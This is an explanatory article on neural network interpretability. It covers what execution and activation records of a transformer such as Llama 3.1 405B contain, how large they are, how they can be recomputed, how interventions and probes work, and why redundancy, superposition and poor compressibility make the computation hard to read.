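# Can a trace of a neural network's computation show how an AI reasons?

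## What would a stack trace of a neural network contain?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding huge quantities of numbers. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that take in text and produce more of it. They run on ordinary computer hardware, so an engineer can log those multiplications and additions, just as programmers log the steps of other software. If someone logged every internal step of an AI system with human-level intelligence, could a person read the system's thoughts from the log?

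Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Its researchers can, for the most part, record the full computation of today's language models, but they can only partly understand it, and one reason is what the record contains.

### Traces in ordinary software

Programmers divide a program into functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one job and can call one another. A stack trace is a list of the function calls in progress at one moment, and many languages print one when a program fails. The short Python program below should work out how many legs an animal has from a clue about the animal, but the table on line 1 is missing spiders.

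```
 1  LEGS = {"ant": 6, "dog": 4}
 2
 3  def find_animal(clue):
 4      if clue == "spins webs":
 5          return "spider"
 6      return "ant"
 7
 8  def count_legs(clue):
 9      animal = find_animal(clue)
10      return LEGS[animal]
11
12  print(count_legs("spins webs"))
```

When Python reaches line 10, it looks for "spider" in the table, does not find it, and stops with this stack trace:

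```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "legs.py", line 12, in <module>
    print(count_legs("spins webs"))
  File "legs.py", line 10, in count_legs
    return LEGS[animal]
KeyError: 'spider'
```

From the bottom up, the trace shows the error (no entry for "spider"), the line where it happened, and the line that called the function containing the error. The Python documentation's *traceback* page lists an option that adds each function's variables, which would also show the programmer that `animal` held the value "spider". The function `find_animal` does not appear because it had finished before the failure, and a stack trace covers only the calls still in progress.

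An execution trace fills that gap. It is a record, in order, of the steps a program took and the values it held. Python comes with a tool for the steps: as the Python documentation's *trace* page explains, it can display each line as the program executes it, and list which functions called which. A debugger supplies the values. For the program above, the two together give this:

| Step | What happened | Value |
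|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line 12 called `count_legs` | `clue` = "spins webs" |
| 2 | Line 9 called `find_animal` | `clue` = "spins webs" |
| 3 | Line 4 compared the clue with "spins webs" | true |
| 4 | Line 5 returned a result | "spider" |
| 5 | Line 9 stored the result | `animal` = "spider" |
| 6 | Line 10 looked for the animal in the table | error |

A programmer can find the fault from either trace in a few seconds, in large part because of the names. The variable `animal` holds an animal, and `count_legs` counts legs. The person who chose those names had a plan (identify the animal, then look up how many legs it has) and wrote one piece of code for each part, so anyone who follows the trace also recovers the plan. The route through the code also depends on the input. With a different clue, Python would have run line 6 instead of line 5, and the programmer could have seen which way the decision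 went from the list of executed lines alone.

These habits already work less well for software that relies on language models. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) studies agents, which are programs that let a language model carry out tasks such as fixing code. According to the paper, an agent's ordinary logs can show where and when a failure occurred but give little insight into why the model responded as it did. The paper's solution is to have a second copy of the model write out reasoning that could connect the prompt to the answer. A further check discards any reasoning that neglects the parts of the prompt with the most influence on the answer. This method doesn't use the model's internals. The result can help with debugging, but it is a reconstruction, because the original model never wrote down those steps.

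People write the code of a neural network, and it is fairly short. SE Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, distinguishes what people design from what training produces. Engineers choose how the network's blocks of numbers fit together, the objective (for a language model, predicting the next piece of text), and the training method. This method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors. It produces everything that lets the finished network write a poem or count a spider's legs, so if the network contains an equivalent of `find_animal`, no person wrote it or gave it a name.

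### From text to the next token

A network's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. In the Python program, the code and the table of legs correspond roughly to the weights, and the contents of `clue` and `animal` correspond to the activations.

Almost all large language models are transformers. The outline of the computation below follows *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the AI platform Hugging Face. The numbers are for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released to the public and described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024). Stronger models have appeared since, but many of their developers have not published the dimensions.

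Suppose the input is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. For each token, the model has a vector, a list of 16,384 numbers called the token's embedding. The computation starts by placing the matching embedding at each position in the text. These vectors are the start of what researchers call the residual stream. Every later part of the network reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

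Next come 126 layers, one after another, each with the same two-part structure. If x is the vector at some position, a layer does the following (leaving out some rescaling):

```
x  becomes  x + Attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)
x  becomes  x + MLP(x)
```

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has 128 attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head uses its weights to derive a query vector from the residual stream. It multiplies that query with a key vector from the same position and from each earlier one, which gives one score per position. The head then converts the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, called attention weights (a confusing name, since they are activations and change with every input). Finally, it uses those fractions to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. At the word "is" in the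 example, a head might put most of its attention weight on "spins" and "webs", and the average would then carry information from those two positions to "is", where the answer has to appear.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the 16,384 numbers into 53,248, passes them through a function whose graph is curved, and compresses the result back to 16,384. People usually call the 53,248 numbers in the middle the transformer's neurons. Without the curved function, successive multiplications by fixed weights would collapse into a single multiplication, and extra MLPs would add nothing.

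After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector at the last position by one more block of weights to get a score for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and that completes one forward pass. Software then picks either the most probable token or a random one in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again for the next one. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes. Between passes, the software usually keeps the old keys and values to save time, and the network has no other memory of earlier passes.

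### The call stack of a dense model

An engineer who halted Llama in the middle of its sixtieth layer would get a stack trace along these lines:

```
generate_next_token
  run_model
    layer 60 of 126
      mlp
        multiply_by_weights
```

The trace would look the same whether the model was counting a spider's legs, proving a theorem or composing a lie. Llama is a dense model, so it uses all the weights in its layers to process every token, and the layers always run in the same order. A full list of the function calls would show attention followed by MLP 126 times for each token. The length of the list would tell a reader how much text went in and came out, but the list would reveal very little else about the content. The names in the trace are accurate, but they only identify parts of the model. The Python program made its decision with an `if` on line 4, whereas a transformer makes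 such a decision through the sizes of the numbers that pass through a fixed sequence of operations.

At the lowest level, the function calls do vary somewhat, for a reason unrelated to the question. Companies that serve a language model to many users process their requests in batches. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains that the fastest way to multiply two blocks of numbers on a graphics processor (GPU) depends on the size of the batch. The software may therefore use different routines as demand changes, so an exact log of the calls would partly reflect how many other people were using the service.

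Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. In these networks, a layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. Meta's team chose a dense design, without experts, for Llama 3 because it makes training more stable, but many recent large models use experts, and their route through the code does depend on the input. A list of these routes would still contain little information. If a model has 100 such layers and each router selects 8 of 128 experts, there are about 1.4 trillion possible selections per layer. Recording one selection takes about 40 bits, so recording the route through the whole network takes about 500 bytes per token. The experts also have no descriptive names. Training determines what each one does, so an engineer who reads "expert 87, layer 41" learns only where the expert is in the network.

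So the informative part of a transformer's run lies in its activations. The nearest equivalent of an execution trace is an activation record, the stored activations of one run of the network. (Programmers have an older and unrelated use for the same phrase: it can mean the block of memory that a single function call occupies.)

### How large the record is

Llama 3's published dimensions let us estimate how big an activation record would be. Meta's team gives 126 layers, a residual stream 16,384 numbers wide, MLPs with 53,248 neurons and 128 attention heads per layer. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the same figures. Each layer of a Llama-style network has four blocks of attention weights and, as *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) sets out, three blocks of MLP weights. With Llama 3's smaller key and value blocks and the vocabulary tables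 at both ends, the 126 layers add up to 405.8 billion weights, which fits the size of the model.

A modest record might contain one residual vector and one vector of neuron activations per layer. That makes 16,384 + 53,248 = 69,632 numbers per layer, or 8,773,632 across all 126 layers. Networks like this commonly store each activation in two bytes, so the record for one token, about four letters of text, would take up about 17.5 megabytes.

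| Part of the record | Numbers per token | Size for 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one vector per layer | 2.1 million | 41 GB |
| MLP neurons, one vector per layer | 6.7 million | 134 GB |
| Attention weights, all heads | 81 million on average | 1.6 TB |

For a text of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, the residual stream and the neurons come to about 175 gigabytes. The attention weights take up far more space. At each position, every head computes one weight for that position and one for each earlier position, so the number of weights grows with the square of the text's length. Over 10,000 tokens, each head computes about 50 million weights, and Llama has 16,128 heads. At the model's maximum length of about 131,000 tokens, the attention weights alone would fill 277 terabytes.

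These figures illustrate scale and would change with different choices about what to log. Llama's MLPs perform the expansion twice and multiply the two results together, so a fuller log might include three vectors of neurons per layer where the table counts one. Including those, the queries, keys and values, the averages that the heads produce, and a second reading of the residual stream between attention and MLP would raise the total to about 57 megabytes per token, excluding attention weights. The log could also be made smaller by leaving out the many numbers that can be computed from the others with simple arithmetic.

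*What's your AI thinking?* (Tekofsky, 2025), an introduction to the reasoning that models write out in words, describes a model's true reasoning as a huge printout of all its activations that nobody could read or understand. This picture is fair, since the modest record would fill about 17,500 pages for each token at 500 numbers to a page. Reading those pages at one number per second, without sleeping, would take a person more than three months. The written reasoning is also a kind of log and is far shorter, but it may not match the computation.

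A large company could store a record of this size. The storage system that Meta built for training Llama 3 holds 240 petabytes and can sustain two terabytes per second, so it could take in the full 10,000-token record, including attention weights, in about a second, and it has room for more than 100,000 such records. Searching the record would be harder. Logs of ordinary software can also be too long for anyone to read, but programmers can search them for the name of a function or the text of an error, while the neural network's record has no such names to search for.

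### Recomputing the record

Nobody needs to store most of this record, because anyone who has the weights and the complete text can recompute it by running the text through the model again. The weights and the tokens determine every activation in a forward pass. Chance enters only when software draws the next token from the probabilities, and the finished text already contains the result of each draw. The text must include any hidden instructions from the developer and any search results or files that the model received.

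The second run is also quicker than the first, because the network can process all the positions together once the text exists. While the model was writing, each pass had to wait for the previous token. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 8 quadrillion operations for 10,000 tokens of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta's team measured around 400 trillion operations per second on each of its GPUs during training, and at that speed sixteen of them would finish in a second or two. The weights take up about 810 gigabytes, less than half as much as the record they regenerate, and the same weights can be used to regenerate the record of every other conversation.

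Engineers already make the same trade in training, where the procedure that adjusts the weights needs the activations from the forward pass. In activation checkpointing, the software discards most of these activations and recalculates them when it needs them. Meta's team considered it an achievement that careful use of memory let them train on sequences of 8,000 tokens without checkpointing.

Access to the weights is a stricter limit than disk space. Anyone with enough hardware can regenerate a record for Llama, because Meta published its weights. If a model's weights are secret, only the developer and those it gives access to can do this.

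Two runs of the same network on the same text may not produce exactly the same numbers. Computers store only a limited number of digits for each value and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. An article by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, shows that adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The company also added the same eight numbers 10,000 times, in a random order each time, and got 102 different totals.

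The forward pass can round differently for the same question because the software splits its long sums differently when more requests arrive together in a batch. A user who sends the same question twice can't control how many other people are sending questions at the same time. Many engineers had blamed the GPUs, which carry out thousands of additions at once and might finish them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for the forward pass, since the same multiplication on the same data gave results identical to the last bit a thousand times in a row.

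To measure the effect, the company gave a model from the Qwen family the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software set to always choose the most probable token. With no random draws, all the answers should have been the same, but there were 80 different ones, and the most frequent appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company changed the three operations that involve long sums so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

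The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang's developers added the method to their program for serving language models. The method guarantees identical results only on the same hardware and software versions, so an investigator who wants to reproduce a run a year later would have to preserve those as well.

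How much this matters depends on the purpose of the record. A recomputed record starts from the saved text, so the words cannot diverge as they did in the Feynman test, and only small differences in the activations remain. For most questions about why a model gave an answer, these differences should be harmless. They could matter where two options were almost tied, as the two phrases for Feynman's birthplace presumably were, and in a mixture-of-experts model, where a tiny change can make a router choose a different expert. An investigator of a serious accident might well prefer activations that the developer saved at the time.

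### Reading and changing activations

Two of the best-known free software libraries for capturing activations are TransformerLens and NNsight. Both attach small functions to the separate modules that make up a network's code, and each function can copy its module's output whenever the module runs. TransformerLens can return every intermediate result of a run in one collection, each labeled. NNsight lets a researcher write ordinary code that reads or alters the activations at any module, and it can send that code to remote machines when a model is too large for the researcher's own.

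The labels in such a collection describe locations, such as the residual stream after layer 20 at the seventh token. In Llama, that location holds 16,384 numbers, and the software doesn't record what any of them represents. Naming each neuron mostly fails because networks store more concepts than they have neurons and each neuron takes part in many of them, an arrangement known as superposition. The Python program stored the fact that the animal is a spider in one place, under the name `animal`, whereas a transformer stores it as a pattern spread across thousands of numbers, all of which take part in other patterns too.

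One way to find out what a pattern does is to change it. In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes some activations in the middle of a run, lets the rest of the forward pass continue as usual, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. The researcher can set activations to zero, add a chosen vector to them, or replace them with activations from a run on a different text. Programmers do the same in a debugger. If someone pauses the leg-counting program after line 9, changes `animal` from "spider" to "ant" and lets it continue, it prints 6. *J-Space* describes nearly the same experiment, in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. They identified one direction in the residual stream for "spider" and another for "ant", swapped the amounts of the two at selected layers,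 and left everything outside those two directions unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. This is good evidence that the "spider" pattern helped produce the original answer, which the unaltered record alone could not have established.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one chosen property from activations. To build a probe for Spanish, a researcher runs the network on many texts in Spanish and other languages and saves one layer's residual vector for each text. A standard fitting procedure then finds a multiplier for each number in the vector, so that the sum of the products tends to be high for Spanish texts and low for the rest. The researcher tests the probe on texts that weren't used in the fitting. If it succeeds, the layer contains enough information to tell Spanish from other languages. The network may not use that information, just as a program may store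 a value in a variable that no later line reads. To find out whether the network uses it, the researcher has to intervene in the computation. A probe also needs labelled examples of a property chosen beforehand, which makes it a poor tool for discovering a thought that nobody expected.

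## Why does understanding each part not explain a large connected system?

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function replaces negative totals with zero, so a neuron with two inputs, A and B, might compute max(0, A + B − 1). A schoolchild could work out its output for any input. Attention takes longer to explain, but it also consists of multiplications, additions and one standard formula.

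Knowing how a neural network was built and what it is for doesn't help much in explaining how it reached a particular answer. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, conclude that these networks shouldn't be called black boxes, because the people who designed and built them know their mechanism, their purpose and the function they are meant to approximate. Every computational system, from a pendulum to a database, can behave unpredictably, so surprising behavior doesn't make a system mysterious. These points are all correct, and nothing magical happens when a network has millions of neurons.

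Part of the difficulty is that what a group of neurons does depends on the connections between them, as even a very small network shows. Let A and B each be 1 (on) or 0 (off), and take two neurons, P = max(0, A + B) and Q = max(0, A + B − 1). If a third neuron computes P − Q, it gives 1 whenever at least one of A and B is on. If its weight for Q is −2 instead of −1, it computes P − 2Q, which gives 1 only when exactly one of them is on. Changing that one weight turns one logical operation into another, although P and Q stay the same.

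### Effects that do not add

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher removes a part and sees what changes. Suppose that A and B are both on, and that the output depends on them in one of three ways:

| How the output depends on A and B | Both on | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough (P − Q) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It requires both (Q) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
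| Their contributions add (P) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing the exact effect of removing each of two parts alone isn't enough to predict the effect of removing both. If either part is enough to produce the output, removing just one changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant, even though removing both eliminates the output. If the output requires both parts, removing either one eliminates it, so each seems wholly responsible and the credit adds up to 200%. The separate tests give the right total only when the two parts' contributions simply add together.

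Philosophers illustrate the either-or case with a story about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by the usual test ("would it have happened anyway?") neither rock broke it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most experiments inside neural networks rely on this same test. He finds this less worrying than it might be because parts of a network often contribute additively, so removing one usually has a measurable effect. When he wrote, nobody had confirmed a case in a large language model where several active parts were each sufficient, though researchers had found a related arrangement in which a second part takes over when the first one fails.

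Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three kinds of dependence (either-or, jointly required and additive) in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model. They spoiled connections one at a time in a normal run and restored them one at a time in a run on an altered text. Spoiling half of an either-or pair does nothing, but restoring half of it brings the output back. The reverse is true of a jointly required pair. The connections they classed as either-or almost always came from parts with the same function, while the jointly required ones typically came from parts with different functions. Their follow-up check is partly circular, since a connection entered the either-or group because spoiling it had made little difference. The additive connections contributed far more to the output than the other two kinds, which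 supports Mueller's caution.

GPT-2 small provides a clear example of redundancy. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads are mainly responsible for copying that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Mary" normally leads "John" by 2.57 in the model's scores, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times the total damage of removing each one separately.

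Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part, even to someone who knows its activation, the sensitivity of the output to it, and the effect of removing it from the intact model. They therefore measure each attention head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses the intact model alone. However, the researcher must already know which main heads to remove. Otherwise, they would have to search through combinations of heads, and those in Llama 3.1 405B form 130 million pairs and about 700 billion groups of three.

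It's not certain that dormant backups are the right explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were active all along and were pushing against the main part. When the main part goes, there is less to push against, and the output holds up better than expected. To tell the two explanations apart, they weakened the main signal gradually. A part that switches on in an emergency should stay flat and then jump, whereas a standing counterweight should change in proportion. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion weights true and false statements to judge, and described each part's contribution to the verdict with a straight line:

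```
contribution = own + γλ
```

Here λ is the strength of the main signal, from +1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and γ is a fixed number for each part. A negative γ means the part opposes the signal. Of the 81 downstream parts tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the parts' contributions at two strengths in between fairly well.

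If this explanation holds generally, it helps anyone reading a record of the computation, because a counterweight leaves traces in an ordinary run and a dormant backup may not. But the 81 parts were chosen for an obvious connection to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions are weak evidence about the rest of the network. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all as counterweights.

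Compensation may also matter less in bigger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of name-copying task on the Pythia family, a set of models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. Where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the correct name's lead, the remaining parts of the model with 410 million weights made up slightly more than the whole loss, while in the model with 12 billion the lead fell by about 0.38. One reason is that parts of the larger model pushed against the correct name much less to begin with, so there was less opposition for the removal to reduce. Simple removal experiments may therefore be more trustworthy on large models than the work on GPT-2 suggests, at least for this task, but 12 billion weights is still small by current standards.

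Even correct accounts of neighboring parts may not combine into a correct account of the whole. Mueller borrows another example from philosophy. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking, but it doesn't follow that the hiker survived because of the boulder. Similarly, part A of a network may strongly affect part B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A has almost no effect on the output because it also activates something that cancels B's contribution. A researcher who keeps only the parts with a clear effect on the output will then miss intermediate steps. Mueller found such a gap in an existing diagram of how a small Pythia model continues a numbered list. The diagram contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it. When he looked for what activated it, he found detectors for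 single numbers, then for series of numbers, then for increasing series. Including every such local influence would fill the gaps but soon make the diagram too big to read.

### More features than neurons

Superposition makes single neurons poor parts to study, because a feature (a pattern of activation that stands for something a person can name) usually involves many neurons.

The smallest useful example stores three features in two neurons. Give each feature a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

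```
feature 1 = ( 1.0,  0.00)
feature 2 = (-0.5,  0.87)
feature 3 = (-0.5, -0.87)
```

The first number in each pair is the reading on neuron 1, and the second is the reading on neuron 2. If several features are active, their vectors add. A reading of −0.5 on neuron 1 fits feature 2 and feature 3 equally well, so the neuron has no single meaning that a programmer could use as its name.

Reading both neurons helps, but it isn't enough by itself to determine the strengths of the three features. A reading of (−0.5, 0.87) fits feature 2 alone at strength 1. It also fits strengths of 1, 2 and 1, or 5, 6 and 5, because the three vectors sum to zero and adding the same amount of all three leaves the reading unchanged. If strengths can't be negative and at least one of the three features is always off, the two numbers are enough to recover all three strengths.

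A similar problem occurs in the network. A later neuron can test for a feature by multiplying the readings by that feature's two numbers and adding the products. When feature 1 is active alone, its test gives 1. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the readings are (0.5, 0.87), and their tests each give only 0.5. When all three features are active, the readings are (0, 0), the same as when none are. Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

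Researchers at Anthropic developed this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Its central experiment is described in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post. The team trained a tiny network to store 400 features in 30 neurons and varied how often the features occurred. When all the features were common, the network stored 30 of them, one per neuron, and left out the rest. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them by having them share neurons, at first in arrangements such as the triangle above and later with five features in two neurons or eight in three.

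The experimenters supplied the features themselves, so the result shows that networks can use superposition, but the evidence that real networks do so is less direct. Anthropic later used a learned dictionary of features to isolate a pattern for "God" in a small language model. The neuron that contributed most to this pattern responded mainly to non-English text. The article also cites a study of image networks and the visual cortex, which found directions across several neurons that were easier to interpret than single neurons. It includes a warning not to expect neat pentagons in a model like GPT-4, which has far more dimensions.

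With those extra dimensions, superposition causes much less interference between features. In the triangle, any two features overlap by −0.5, measured by cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites). The overlap between two random directions in d dimensions is typically around 1/√d. For Llama's residual stream, with 16,384 dimensions, that is 1/128, or less than 1%. A vector of that size can therefore hold far more features than it has dimensions, with little interference between any two. But the interference adds up as more features become active. With 100 other features active at full strength in random directions, a test for a feature that is absent would typically be off by about 0.08, which is probably too little to disrupt the network. With 16,000 active, it would be off by about 1, as much as if the feature were present.

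A feature present in one layer may not last, either. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families they examined, adjacent layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Two random vectors in a model with 4,096 dimensions would very rarely have a similarity as low as −0.1. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

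They interpret the pattern as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing those that don't fit the context. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern, so it isn't inevitable in transformers. Where it does occur, someone who reads "spider" off the output of layer 20 may be seeing a candidate that layer 21 removes.

### Modules and levels

People understand some very large systems, such as cars and companies, usually without considering all the parts at once. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, explained why this is possible in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each subsystem are much stronger than interactions between subsystems.

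His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach about the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. An engineer can therefore study one room and ignore the others over a short period, and needs only the average temperature of each room over a long one. In a table of how strongly each cubicle affects every other, the large numbers would form blocks along the diagonal, and the rest would be close to zero.

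Simon thought that such systems should be common because they are easier to build. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 pieces, and whose unfinished assemblies fall apart when they are interrupted. One builds stable units of ten pieces, so he loses little work at each interruption, while the other has to start the watch again. Simon calculated that with a 1% chance of interruption at each piece, the second watchmaker would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. It's not obvious that this applies to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together and doesn't lose its work when interrupted, so it has no comparable need for stable subassemblies.

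The design of a transformer also does little to separate its parts. Because all the parts share the residual stream, Llama 3.1 405B has about 131 million possible direct routes from one part to another. Training could still leave most of these routes almost unused, and the evidence from experiments on language models is mixed. Ahmad and colleagues found that one or two neurons carried more than half of the true-or-false verdict in each of their four models. But those neurons also influenced dozens of others, and Patrawala and colleagues' results suggest that neighboring layers are too closely linked to study separately.

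Gong and colleagues' work gives some support for modules. When they removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the backups for the name-copying heads no longer stood out, so compensation follows particular connections rather than being a general response to damage. All of these experiments used narrow tasks. They show that some functions have a recognizable location, but not that a whole network divides up as neatly as Simon's building.

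In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that someone who knew those laws could work upward from them to explain the world. Large collections of particles require new concepts at each level of size. The ammonia molecule, for example, is a small pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so it has no lasting orientation. The sugar molecules in living things are too large to do this, so they keep a fixed left- or right-handed form, even though the underlying laws treat left and right alike. Someone who studied only the particles' equations would have little reason to invent the concept of a handed molecule.

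Physicists can't calculate the behavior of the large lumps of matter in Anderson's examples atom by atom, but a computer calculates a neural network's output from its weights every time somebody uses the model. The difficulty is that we lack a vocabulary for the steps in between, in which "the model identified the animal and then recalled its legs" would be a statement that someone could check.

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of where such a vocabulary belongs. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels of description for an information-processing system, which a cash register can illustrate. At the computational level, the register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the items. At the algorithmic level, it represents prices as decimal digits and adds them column by column from the right, carrying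 when necessary. At the implementational level, it uses gears or a chip. Two registers can both add prices but use different algorithms and hardware. The algorithm also explains mistakes that are hard to understand at the other levels. For example, a register that fails to carry will add 12 and 13 correctly but give 31 for 14 and 27.

Guest and colleagues argue that people already understand neural networks, and their argument covers the top and bottom levels of this scheme. Engineers know what they trained the network to do and what arithmetic it performs. They didn't choose the algorithm, which is the middle level, and a log of the arithmetic doesn't identify it. Someone who asks how a model reasons is usually asking about the algorithm.

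### Short code, long weights

There may be no short middle-level description of a trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, begin by contrasting a network's code with its weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Students learn how that code works and can adapt it to new problems. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every one, but nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

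Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the reason is that such a system is hard to compress into a short description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Lillicrap and Kording think that any small set of rules for playing Go well would leave out a lot of useful information. The everyday world seems similar. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones, but nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. People recognize roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know a good deal about each. A network with human abilities would have to store comparable knowledge, so it should be at least as hard to compress as one that only plays Go or only labels photographs.

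They also argue that a few quantities cannot describe a brain or a network the way temperature and pressure describe a gas. Averages work for a gas, despite its astronomical number of atoms, because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry effects of experience from long ago, so averaging over the cells would discard the information that makes the brain work. The same is true of a network's weights.

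*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) describes a language model as a whole, much as temperature and pressure describe a gas. It treats the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B as a single moving point and reports, among other regularities, that the stream changes faster in the later layers. This may well be a useful fact about transformers, but it wouldn't help anyone tell whether the model was thinking about spiders or ants.

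Lillicrap and Kording's argument is strong for the network as a whole but weaker for a single answer. If the table in the leg-counting program listed a million species, no short rule would reproduce it, but the trace for "spins webs" would still have six steps, because only one entry matters on that run. Much of their evidence concerns the quantity of knowledge, and a system can use a fairly simple procedure to draw on a huge store of facts. Go is the harder case because the skill itself seems difficult to summarize. If a model judges a legal argument or a business plan the way a Go player judges a position, even a perfect account of one decision might list thousands of considerations that each mattered a little.

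Short descriptions aren't always intelligible. According to Lillicrap and Kording, networks that classify ImageNet photographs don't readily compress below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions are no easier for people to understand. A language model's weights are already a kind of compression of its training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 60 terabytes of text, and the weights take up 0.8 terabytes. They are too small to hold a copy of all that text, so training must have found many regularities in it, but the weights don't store those regularities in a form that anyone can read.

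Lillicrap and Kording say there may be an intermediate language for describing what trained networks do, and they don't claim to have proved that understanding is impossible. Their test for a useful intermediate language is whether people could use it to write a strong image recognizer or Go program directly, without any training. Nobody can do this for a modern language model, but the test is very demanding. Doctors can find out why a patient has a fever without knowing how to build a human body, and an investigator who wants to know why a model gave one harmful answer needs to know much less than how to write the whole model by hand.

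Researchers have found some regularities at this smaller scale. Ahmad and colleagues used straight lines to describe, with only a few numbers, how one part of a network responds to another. In four models from different companies, they could partly predict the strength of the response from the weights alone. Learned dictionaries of features are a more ambitious attempt at a vocabulary. Neither comes close to passing Lillicrap and Kording's test, but both show that people can describe some of the structure between the arithmetic and the finished answer.

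Lillicrap and Kording also concede that strong modularity, if it exists, could make a system easier to understand, and they recommend finding out exactly which properties help. They argue that an artificial network is a good place to look because researchers have all the information about it and can run any experiment they like. Kording and a colleague had already taken this approach with a microprocessor.

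## What have complete records of small systems revealed?

Researchers have had complete or nearly complete data on several systems far smaller than Llama, including a 1970s microprocessor, a roundworm, and a transformer that only adds two numbers. Engineers already knew how the microprocessor worked, which makes it a good test of the methods.

### A microprocessor running Donkey Kong

Neuroscientists can rarely check whether a method has explained a brain correctly, because nobody knows the correct explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches). This chip and a nearly identical version of it ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and Atari's video game console.

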